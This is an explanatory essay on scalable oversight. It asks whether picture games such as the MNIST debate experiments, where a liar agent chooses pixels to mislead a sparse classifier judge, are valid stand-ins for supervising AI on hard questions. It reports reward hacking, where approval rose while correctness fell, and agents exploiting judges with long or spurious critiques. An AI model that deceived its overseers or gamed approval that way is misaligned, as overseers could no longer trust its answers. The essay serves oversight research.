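# Whether picture-based toy tasks are valid substitutes for large questions in scalable oversight experiments

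## Oversight experiments and why they use substitute tasks

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot evaluate unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The supervisor is usually a person, but sometimes a weaker AI model stands in for one. In debate, the best-known proposal, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate is hard to test because experimenters need to know the right answer to score the judge, but the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Some researchers have therefore tested it with pictures. Two agents see a whole picture, and the judge must decide what it shows from a few pixels that the agents choose to reveal. How far results from this game apply to supervising real AI systems is an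 open question, and it depends on what the picture is supposed to replace.

### An answer that the supervisor cannot check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems. An AI model that the company had not released did most of the work. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error that invalidated the argument of one paper and damaged two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

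About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People have to check the rest by reading them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading may not be enough to check a proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician, a colleague of the writer, who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

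If a company wants to train its next model by rewarding correct proofs of this kind, someone must decide which proofs are correct. A training process that rewards approval also rewards every error the approver misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this on a small scale in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics questions, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Mathematics is a mild case because an expert or a proof checker can often find the error eventually. Kenton and colleagues name summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as harder cases.

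### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
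5. One agent gains exactly what the other loses (the game is zero-sum), and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can.

The judge can simply be told to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a model trained to predict their verdicts could do most of the judging. The debates also train the agents. Once the agents have learned to play, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer.

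The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither agent is expected to be neutral. Debate is supposed to keep them honest on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues admit that everything depends on this assumption, and that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

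Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent proposes an answer and argues for it without an opponent. In most versions, the judge may ask the agent questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the protocol to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. Comparing debate with a judge who works alone would not show what the opponent adds, because hearing from even one better-informed agent gives a judge more to go on.

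Comparisons between debate and consultancy are easy to get wrong. Experimenters have often made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges then do worse than under debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this establishes little, since a judge who hears both sides will naturally do better than one who hears only the wrong side in half the cases. Letting the consultant choose its side creates a different problem. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would have scored very well without providing any oversight.

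### One line of argument for a whole tree

The complete case for Alaska or Bali would include beaches, prices, the weather in February, jet lag, every reply to these points and every reply to those replies. These arguments form a tree with too many branches for anyone to read. A debate follows one branch. The hope is that one branch is enough, because each agent picks the statement that serves it best. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge has some reason to think that her other objections would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best first move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a novice who watches two strong players finish one game can count the score and learn something about who opened better.

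Another of their examples, a counting problem, shows exactly how this works. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can test a single number but has no time to test them all. Alice must also state how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process for about twenty rounds, until they are arguing over one number, which the judge tests. Alice's claim about that number will be false if her total was false, while Bob will have no false count to point to if her total is true. The judge can therefore trust the total after testing one number in a million, provided that Bob never misses a false count.

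Irving and colleagues express the same hope in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. With one agent presenting an answer, this judge can settle the questions in the class NP, those for which every true "yes" has a certificate x that the judge can check in polynomial time, written ∃x H(q, x). One example is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long logical formula, since such an assignment may take very long to find but is quick to check. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the judge can settle ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds a quantifier. If the number of statements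 may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists generally believe, though nobody has proved it, that PSPACE is larger. If they are right, debate can settle questions that a single agent can't, which is the theoretical argument for adding a second agent.

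Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies only, and the arguments depend heavily on the assumption of optimal play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy can exist without any training process being able to find it. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also doubt that AI's advantage over people lies mainly in computation, and think it more likely that AI systems will have learned facts about the world that people have not. Another problem can arise even when the agents are competent, because a dishonest debater can sometimes use little computation to produce an argument that its opponent needs a lot of computation to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this obfuscated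 arguments problem a major obstacle for the earlier theory, and offers a protocol that overcomes it for a restricted class of sufficiently stable problems. Theory therefore gives a reason to try debate, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

### The missing answer key

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a dilemma in testing debate on the questions that matter. If developers had a source of truth for those questions, they would train models on it directly and have no use for debate, but without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The small task with known answers is then the substitute task, and the target problem is the real oversight problem that the experimenters want to learn about.

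Experiments without pictures face the same problem and also use substitute tasks. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics questions with reference answers, which they withheld during debate training and used only for scoring. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model to attempt a task and experts with the skills the non-experts lack evaluate the outcome. In both cases, someone outside the oversight process can tell whether an answer is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a concern about their own benchmark, that a method may do well only in domains where ground truth is available. It is hard to see how an experiment that depends on ground truth could resolve that concern.

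Irving and Askell also listed what a good substitute task needs. Wrong answers must be plausible, or honesty wins no matter how poor the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge. A definitive argument must be too long for the debate, because if an agent can write out a full proof, the opponent has no role. The judge must also be able to check something. Two debaters who saw a coin land cannot usefully argue about the result before a judge who will never see the coin. Irving and Askell listed realism as an ideal, and expected that researchers might have to start with synthetic tasks and work up to realistic ones.

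### Why pictures, then and now

A hidden picture easily satisfies much of that list. The label is known, the supply of examples is endless, almost any label is plausible to someone who has seen two pixels, and no agent can fake a revealed pixel. But the pressing reason for using pictures in 2018 was that debate was meant for agents that argue in ordinary language, and no such agents were available. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the proposal, called the language modelling of the day "insufficient for this task" and moved the test to images, where the agents knew more than the judge instead of being more capable. The full image became "a stand-in for information beyond human scale", and each pixel a stand-in for a point made in discussion. In the first such game, the judge was a small neural network that guessed handwritten digits from four or six pixels,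 and debate raised its accuracy well above its accuracy on random pixels.

Another, more literal reason for using pictures is that some real questions come with material too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues give the example of asking whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports cosmic inflation. Their solution was to let the agents reveal small parts of the material as they argue, and showing a digit one pixel at a time is an extreme case of this.

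Irving and Askell also proposed a way to do without capable language models by using people instead, with two human debaters and a human judge, and applying the lessons to AI systems later. In one informal trial, the debaters argued a question from theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding. A digit game could not have revealed this kind of failure. But human debaters hesitate when they invent details, and a judge who learns to listen for this will catch liars by a method that may be useless against an AI system.

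Language models can now debate, so the 2018 reason for using pictures no longer holds, and experiments that still use them need a different one. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates on code, logic and mathematics, using current models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debaters and weaker models as judges. They found that debate outperformed consultancy once the judge was capable enough. Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to argue both sides.

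Experimenters use substitute tasks to gain more control. When Irving and Askell planned their human debates, they wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest, but saw that with mediocre debaters honesty may win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. However much the debaters practise, a better strategy may exist. This uncertainty remains with language models. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every question because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues also report that in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which used a similar set-up but different models and easier problems, the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. With language models, it is very hard to tell whether such a result comes from debate itself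 or from how the debaters were trained.

An experimenter can get much closer to finding the best play in a picture game than in a debate over a large question, because the moves are few and the judge is a program that the agents can consult as often as they like. Irving and colleagues used tree search instead of training their digit agents, simulating 10,000 continuations for every move to approximate the best play against that particular judge. With coarser pictures, a computer can find the best play exactly. If the experimenter cuts a picture into 36 squares and allows four to be revealed, the computer can check all 58,905 possible selections and the roughly 1.4 million orders in which to reveal them.

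Picture games also don't require a model to pretend. Experiments with prompted language models assume, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say of their own, that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves reasonably like one that is really misaligned. Picture games don't need this assumption because the dishonest agent is a search procedure with a goal. If the search is exhaustive, the agent deceives the judge as well as the rules and the picture allow.

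## The digit experiments of 2018 and 2019

For the first picture game, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, in white on black. Their headline result was that debate raised the accuracy of a judge who sees six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later that year, described the result as a boost to the judge's accuracy and called it promising, but asked for more research on whether debate scales. However, the two percentages measure different things. About half of the rise comes from letting debaters choose the pixels, and the rest comes from a rule change that also alters what counts as a correct verdict.

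A 2026 rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, has superseded the 2018 experiment and its 2019 replication. It keeps the basic design and adds comparisons that neither study made. Irving and colleagues called their experiments "quite preliminary" in OpenAI's announcement.

### How the game works

The judge is a sparse classifier, a neural network trained to classify a picture from a few visible pixels. Irving and colleagues took its design from a public tutorial on digit recognition and changed only the input. They trained one judge on four pixels per image and another on six, picked at random from the nonzero pixels (those with some ink). The four-pixel judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time and the six-pixel judge 59.4%, while random guessing would score about 10%.

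After that, the judge was frozen, so the debates did not change it. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge together with the agents would be a particularly bad test of debate, because someone would have to tell the judge the right answer during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that.

One game then runs as follows:

1. Both agents see the whole picture. The judge sees none of it.
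2. The experimenters make one agent honest and the other a liar. The honest agent names the true digit and the liar names some other digit.
3. The agents take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge can see four or six. They can choose pixels to mislead but cannot alter them.
4. The judge network looks at the mask, meaning the revealed pixels with the rest hidden, and gives each of the ten digits a score.
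5. The agent whose digit has the higher score wins. The scores of the other eight digits do not count.

The network's input does not include the digits the agents have named. The experimenters use those digits only in the last step, to choose which two of the ten scores to compare.

The original proposal does not require any agent to lie, but Irving and colleagues assigned roles in this experiment to test whether honesty is the best strategy. If the honest agent can beat every possible liar, an agent that learned to play perfectly would have no reason to lie.

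Precommitment is the rule that the liar must name its digit before any pixel appears. Irving and colleagues also ran the game without this rule. In that version, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge gives any wrong digit the highest score.

The agents chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible continuations of a game and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each of the 10,000 samples per move, or rollouts, followed the game to the last pixel and looked up the judge's scores for the finished mask. The agent then played the move that the search had visited most often. To decide which pixel *a* to explore next from a partly filled mask *s*, the search used the quantity

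U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N counts earlier visits, the sum runs over all available pixels *b*, c is 1, and P is one divided by the number of nonzero pixels. The value for a pixel falls each time the search visits it, so the search moves on to pixels it has visited less. In the standard method, the search adds this quantity to the average result of the move so far. In Go programs that use the method, a trained network supplies P, which guides the search towards good moves. The digit agents had no such network, so P was the same for every pixel.

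The agents could miss good moves even with full access to the judge on the test pictures. A digit with 100 nonzero pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six reveals, and 10,000 rollouts cover a very small share of them.

Irving and colleagues tested precommitment by playing nine games for each picture, one for every lie the liar could tell, and the liar won the picture if any lie succeeded. Because the search was imperfect, this gave the liar nine chances to benefit from a blunder by the honest agent. To reduce the effect of luck, they played each game three times with different random seeds and took the mean. Without this adjustment, the honest agent's win rate would have been 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

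### What happened

| Pixels | First to move | Random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest agent | – | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | – | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean of the two | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest agent | – | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | – | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean of the two | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The column for random pixels gives the judge's accuracy without debate. The other two columns give the share of pictures on which the honest agent won.

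Even without precommitment, the judge does better on pixels from a debate than on random ones. This is a little surprising, because a liar chose half of the debate pixels to mislead it. In the announcement, Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie. That would explain the result, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The advantage over random pixels is only 2.8 percentage points with four pixels, no precommitment and the honest agent moving first.

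The honest agent does better in every version when the liar moves first. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. If a plan wins for the agent who moves first, the agent who moves second can use it too, by treating each of its opponent's moves as if it came one turn later, in reply to the pixel just revealed. Going second is therefore never a disadvantage under perfect play, and it gives the agent the benefit of the last word. Without precommitment, the honest agent gains 17.4 points from going second with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, it gains only about three with either number of pixels.

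The mean is the fairest summary of each pair because in a real debate nobody would know which agent was honest, so nobody could arrange for the liar to go first.

Precommitment makes the largest difference in the table, adding 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Irving and colleagues see this as the reason short debates can be powerful at all. An agent that has to declare its argument in advance leaves its opponent much less to rebut. The same principle applies to the holiday debate, where an agent that opens with Alaska and later says "Wait, no... Hawaii!" should lose. But precommitment also changes how the experimenters count a success, and the headline comparison does not separate the two effects.

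### Two ways to count a success

When the judge sees random pixels, it is right if the true digit scores highest of all ten. Debate without precommitment uses the same ten-way test. With precommitment, the true digit only has to score higher than the one false digit the liar has named, and the honest agent can pick a new set of pixels for each lie.

In this example game, a judge will see six pixels from a picture of a 5. The opening follows a sample game from the announcement, and the rest is invented. The liar tries to make the judge see a 6 by revealing pixels along the curve at the bottom of the 5. The honest agent responds with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink. This defeats the lie if the liar named 6 at the start. But if the liar named no digit, the honest agent's pixels have given it another chance, because a curve at the bottom and ink at the top right could well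 be an 8. The liar then uses its last pixel to make the 8 more convincing, and the judge guesses 8.

If the liar had named 8 at the start, the honest agent would have ignored the 6 and chosen the pixels that fit an 8 worst, perhaps the sharp corner at the top left of the 5. The judge might then have started to favour 6, but this would no longer have helped the liar.

| What the liar named | Score for 5 (true) | Score for 6 | Score for 8 | All other digits together | Highest of ten | Winner of the game |
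|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 34 | 22 | 37 | 7 | 8 | liar |
| 6 | 36 | 19 | 41 | 4 | 8 | honest agent |
| 8 | 35 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 6 | honest agent |

In all three games, the digit the judge rates most likely is wrong, so the judge fails each time by the standard used for the 59.4% figure. Yet the honest agent wins both games with precommitment, and if it also beats the other seven lies, this picture counts towards the 88.9%. A picture can therefore count as a success in the headline figure even though the judge would never have chosen the right digit from all ten.

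On the ten-way test, the judge scores 74.4% with six pixels from a debate and 59.4% with six random pixels, a gain of 15 points compared with the headline gain of 29.5. With four pixels, the gain on the same test is 11.5 points, compared with a headline gain of 37. The smaller gains are the appropriate measure of how much debate improves the judge's own accuracy. Debate still helps, even though Irving and colleagues describe this version of the game as harder for honesty than the one they intend.

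The 88.9% also lacks its own baseline, which would be the judge's accuracy when the liar has to name its digit before the judge sees six random pixels. That accuracy would be at least 59.4%, because whenever the true digit has the highest of the ten scores, it also beats the named lie. It would probably be a good deal higher, because the digit that scores highest on a few random pixels will usually not be the one the liar has named. Irving and colleagues do not report this figure, so it is impossible to say how much of the 88.9% comes from the choice of pixels and how much from the easier comparison between two digits instead of ten.

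The 88.9% is still meaningful. If the true digit can beat all nine lies, an agent that wants to win can name the true digit. A user of debate would take the agent's answer, so that answer has to be right. The 88.9% therefore measures selection accuracy (how often the agent's proposed answer is correct) more than judge accuracy (how often the judge's own verdict is correct). It is a mistake to compare it with a figure for judge accuracy and call the difference an improvement in the judge.

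Similar comparisons have gone wrong elsewhere. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that earlier debate experiments used the wrong baseline, because judge accuracy matches what they want to measure when two agents debate simultaneously but not under consultancy.

### Why the lies were mostly 8s and 9s

Irving and colleagues also looked at which lies succeeded. When the judge sees six random pixels, its errors show no obvious pattern. In debates with precommitment, the successful lies concentrate on 8 and 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

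They think this is likely an artifact of the rule that agents may reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 does, plus a stroke that closes the loops, so almost any pixel the honest agent can show from a 5 might also appear in an 8. The best evidence against the 8 would be an empty, black spot where the missing stroke should be, but the rules do not let the honest agent show it. The same problem arises when the honest agent must defend a 4 against a 9, whose top is closed where the 4's is often open.

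If this is right, some of the liar's wins were due to the rule rather than to debate itself. An honest agent allowed to show black pixels might have won those games. But the change could also have helped the liar, who would have gained new moves too, and a judge trained only on ink would have needed new training to interpret black pixels. Irving and colleagues did not run that version, so their explanation remains a guess, though it fits the pattern of errors well.

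The pattern shows how a search exploits a frozen judge. The judge confuses digits in many ways on random pixels, but most of these confusions never produce winning lies because an honest opponent can correct them. The search finds the few that the opponent cannot correct and uses them repeatedly.

### The replication of 2019

In 2019, Vojtěch Kovařík and four colleagues rebuilt the digit game at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams do research projects. They varied the number of pixels (four, six or ten) and the strength of the search, from agents that moved at random to agents that used 100,000 rollouts per move. They also tried the game on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes and shoes in the same format as the digits.

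The camp team's results on digits closely resembled the originals, and the honest agent won more often when the judge could see more pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, the honest agent's win rates were somewhat lower throughout. The team attributed this to the size of the game. Clothes fill more of the picture than digits do, so there are many more pixels to choose from and the search is harder. This can only be part of the explanation, since a larger game also makes the search harder for the liar. A weak search may hurt the honest agent more, because it must withstand nine different lies while the liar needs only one to work, but the experiment did not test this.

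The replication also revised the 2018 finding on move order. The agent that moved second had a large advantage when the search was weak, but most of that advantage disappeared as the search became stronger. The camp team concluded that being able to react to the opponent is not decisive in this game. They suspect that the agent with the last move did better because a weak search works better when fewer moves remain. If they are right, the gaps of 14 and 17 points in the 2018 results arose largely because 10,000 rollouts were too few, and perfect agents would show smaller gaps.

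The evidence for this is thin, because strong search took so much computation that the camp team tested it on few pictures. They evaluated random play on 10,000 pictures, but used 4,000 for 100 rollouts, 400 for 1,000 rollouts, and 100 for each of the two strongest settings. With 100 pictures, an agent whose true win rate is 75% could easily score from 67% to 83%. The team suggested that the small samples might explain why win rates seemed to drop between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and why some of their figures differed from those of 2018. They also used a slightly different version of the tree search. The replication is therefore good evidence that the 2018 result was not a fluke of one program, but weak evidence about anything that depends on a difference of a few percentage points at the strongest settings.

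The camp team had a further reservation about the numbers they were reproducing. They wanted to know how often agents who are free to choose their answers would choose the right one. To define this, let v(A, B) be the expected result for an agent that defends answer A against an opponent that defends answer B. For digits, these values fill a ten-by-ten table, and choosing an answer amounts to playing a game on that table. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own. The *truth-promotion likelihood* is the probability that an agent names the correct answer when it plays such an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, one is picked at random.

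This can differ a great deal from the honest agent's average performance. Suppose the true digit always beats eight of the nine lies and always loses to the ninth. The honest agent wins most debates, but an agent that knows about the ninth lie will tell it, provided that no other digit beats that lie. The 2018 method accounts for this by counting the picture as a loss if even one lie succeeds. The method can also be too strict. Suppose the true digit is 5, and 5 loses to 8, 8 loses to 3, and 3 loses to 5, while all other digits lose to these three. As in rock-paper-scissors, the agents at equilibrium name each of the three a third of the time. They therefore give the right answer a third of the time, but the 2018 method still counts the picture as a complete loss.

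The camp team warned that averaging the honest agent's win rates over both orders of play does not give the truth-promotion likelihood. They reported the win rates anyway because these could be compared with the 2018 results and because measuring the likelihood rigorously would have needed more computing power.

### Training a classifier from debates

The most original part of the replication was an attempt to use debates for their intended purpose, as a training signal. The camp team took a new neural network that could see whole digits and tried to teach it to read them without giving it any labels. One round of training had three steps:

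1. The network looks at a picture and proposes a digit.
2. One agent defends that digit in a debate before the six-pixel judge, against an opponent that has not committed itself to any answer.
3. If the proposed digit wins, training adjusts the network to make that answer more likely. If it loses, nothing changes.

Training was stable, and the network became significantly more accurate than the debates it learned from. The camp team thought this was probably because some of the errors cancelled out. As an invented example, suppose that "4" wins on 70 out of 100 pictures of a 4, and that the debates reward "9" on the other 30. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the 30 from the 70, a network that learns the answer with the most rewards will output "4" for all 100. The errors cancel out only if they are scattered. If one style of 5 reliably passed for an 8, the network would learn to label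 that style as an 8.

In the 2018 design, which the camp team followed, the judge learns from labelled digits before any debate takes place. The network was given no labels, so information from them reached it only indirectly, through a judge that had seen only fragments of each picture. A company that wanted to train a model on questions without known answers would first have to find a judge with comparable training.

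The debating may also have contributed little. To save computing time, the camp team used agents with only 100 rollouts per move. They acknowledged that training on these agents' debates gives about the same performance as training on debates in which the agents reveal pixels at random. They expected stronger debaters to produce a much better classifier, but did not have the computing power to test this.

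## The argument from a picture to a real question

A mathematician who must decide whether an AI model's 300-page proof is correct might consult two other models that have read all of it. One says the proof is sound, the other says it contains a fatal error, and each may show her three passages. This has roughly the same structure as the digit game, in which two agents see the whole image and the judge sees only six pixels that they select. A network guesses digits better when debaters choose its pixels, but we can't infer anything about the mathematician from that result.

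Irving and colleagues connected picture tasks to real questions through a metaphor. Debate is for situations in which the agents see the big picture and the judge does not, so they replaced the metaphorical picture with an actual one. They also proposed a version for people, in which two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog with a judge who cannot see it, and each may reveal one pixel. They conceded that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

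### Five premises

Without the metaphor, the argument starts from the result that debate helped honest answers win in the picture game, and concludes that debate will help them win on the target problem. It needs five premises in between:

1. The revealed parts of a picture bear on its class in the way that arguments bear on the answer to a large question.
2. The judge can trust the evidence, and the judge and the agents agree on what it means, in the target problem as in the picture.
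3. A judge who knows less than the agents behaves like a judge who reasons less well than they do.
4. Under pressure from a skilled liar, a sparse classifier makes the kinds of errors that a human judge would make.
5. The measured gain comes from the mechanism that is supposed to make debate work at scale.

Under premise 1, six passages play the same role for the proof as six pixels do for the digit. The match need not be perfect. For instance, one passage that divides by zero can invalidate a whole proof, while a single pixel rarely identifies the digit. But the agents must face a similar task in both cases. The honest agent has to find a few parts that reveal the truth about the whole, while its opponent looks for parts that mislead.

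Premise 2 is easy to satisfy in the picture, because the agents cannot fake a pixel. The mathematician can likewise check that a passage appears in the proof, but it is harder for her to check an agent's claim that the passage follows from a well-known theorem. She may also understand a technical term slightly differently from the agents.

Premise 3 is the boldest of the five. The digit judge faces a knowledge gap, meaning that the agents have information the judge lacks. A person who saw the whole picture would usually name the digit at once. The mathematician faces an ability gap, meaning that the agents can reason or compute in ways she cannot, even with the same information. She could have all 300 pages and still overlook the error. Irving and colleagues openly substituted a knowledge gap for an ability gap, because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people. According to Pallavi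 Sudhir and colleagues, several later debate experiments with language models also used missing information to simulate missing ability, while others used a larger model to debate than to judge. In their own work, they gave a calculator to the agents but not to the judge, which comes closer to an ability gap because both sides could read the same school mathematics question.

On premise 4, the search in the digit game found the weak points of one network, which readily mistook a 5 for an 8. People have other weak points. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. A mathematician who has long expected a theorem to be true may check a proof of it less carefully. If premise 4 is false, a lie that fails to fool the network could still fool her, through methods that can't be used with only six pixels.

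Premise 5 concerns the opponent, who is supposed to make debate work at scale by exposing lies that the judge would otherwise miss. But two agents who see the picture might also help the judge for other reasons, for example because almost any pixel an informed agent selects is more informative than a random one. That kind of gain would give no reason to expect opponents to catch false claims about proofs.

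### Three kinds of validity

Social scientists have terms for doubts like these. *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences* (Jiménez-Buedo and Russo, 2021) traces the terms to Donald Campbell, who in 1957 separated the question of whether the treatment made a difference in a given experiment from the question of which other populations, settings and variables the effect extends to.

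The first question is about internal validity. In *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, Guala (2003) calls a result internally valid if the factor the experimenter credits with an effect did cause it in the experiment. It is not internally valid to credit the debaters' choice of pixels with the whole headline gain in the digit game, because the scoring changed too. It is safer to credit that choice with the 15-point gain on the ten-way test, but even this gain can't be credited to the presence of an opponent, because Irving and colleagues ran no version in which a single agent picked all the pixels.

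A result has external validity if the same cause has the same effect in other settings. Repeating the digit game with pictures of clothes tested how far the result extends to other pictures.

Campbell and his co-author Cook later added construct validity, which concerns whether the things in an experiment represent the concepts researchers use to describe them. In the digit game, the "judge" is a network that sees six pixels, and a "lie" is the name of a wrong digit. An inference from this game to weak judges in general has construct validity only if the network is weak in the relevant sense. Cook and Campbell also listed a type of validity for statistical inferences, which would cover doubts about a win rate measured on only 100 pictures.

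Jiménez-Buedo and Russo complain that many discussions of experiments drop construct validity and treat its problems as internal or external ones. That habit would be harmful here, because a researcher who thinks the digit result lacks only external validity will repeat the game with clothes, animals and street scenes. The researcher may find the same gain every time and still not know whether a judge who sees too few pixels can represent one who lacks ability. The first four premises are largely claims about constructs, because they concern what a pixel, a piece of evidence, a judge and an error represent. Premise 5 requires internal validity first, to establish what caused the gain in the picture game, and then external validity, because the same cause has to operate in the target.

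Jiménez-Buedo and Russo also insist that validity is a property of inferences, not of experiments. The same digit results can support one conclusion but not another.

### Five conclusions and what they need

| Conclusion | Example | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty can win somewhere | The honest agent beats every lie about most digits before a six-pixel judge | none |
| A general claim is false | It is not true that debate helps every judge who beats chance | none, if the picture meets the claim's assumptions |
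| One protocol beats another | Debate helps the mathematician more than consultancy does | all five, but errors that affect both protocols equally do no harm |
| The gain will have a certain size | Debate adds 15 points to the mathematician's accuracy | all five, with matching quantities |
| A design has a flaw | A liar that names no answer can move from one lie to another | only those on which the flaw depends |

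A sound experiment is enough to show that honesty can win in some setting. This conclusion is modest, but a sceptic might have expected a liar who controls half the evidence to mislead such a weak judge nearly every time.

A comparison between protocols can still hold when some of the premises fail. If the mathematician misunderstands a tenth of all passages, she may do so equally often under debate and under consultancy, and the better protocol would still do better. Other differences between the picture game and the real question affect the two protocols unequally. No agent can invent a pixel, so an opponent in the picture game never gets to expose an invention, and the game may understate the advantage of debate. The game may also overstate that advantage, because the mathematician may lose patience when two agents contradict each other about every line, and no network would.

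Predicting the size of a gain is much harder. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) uses the example of smaller school classes, which help pupils more when the teachers are good. In a simple linear model, the effect of smaller classes is b + gW, where W is teacher quality, g is the extra benefit per unit of quality, and b is the part of the effect that does not depend on teachers. To predict the effect in another school system, one needs to know W there, and also that the same causes are at work there with the same b and g.

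The formula can fail even within the digit game. On the ten-way test, debate gained 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. If W is the number of pixels, a straight line through these two results has g = 1.75 and b = 4.5, which predicts a gain of 39.5 points with 20 pixels. But a judge who sees 20 random pixels may already be right too often for debate to add that much. Applying the formula to a proof would also require deciding how many pixels a passage is worth.

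Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues look for a trend instead of a single figure. They define the agent score difference as log p⊤ − log p⊥, where p⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent argues for that. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, and an agent rewarded for the judge's approval does better by telling the truth. In their small test, this incentive to tell the truth grew under debate as the agents became more persuasive. They suggest it may keep growing as AI systems improve, but say the trend doesn't guarantee this for systems more capable than people.

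Sometimes a design flaw found in a picture game applies to the real question without any of the premises. For example, it is wrong to compare judge accuracy with selection accuracy whether the task involves digits or proofs. A flaw in the rules may depend on parts of the premises. A liar can succeed by moving from lie to lie only if the same evidence fits several wrong answers, which is part of premise 1, and the judge fails to hold the change of story against the liar, which is part of premise 4. But a designer who learns of this flaw from a picture game can require precommitment as a precaution without first proving that the flaw would occur in the target.

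### When a failure refutes a theory

Most theories of debate predict that honesty wins if certain assumptions hold. When honesty loses in a picture game, either the theory is wrong or one of the assumptions was false. A loss can seem more informative than a win because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, but a loss is a counterexample to the theory only if the picture meets all the assumptions.

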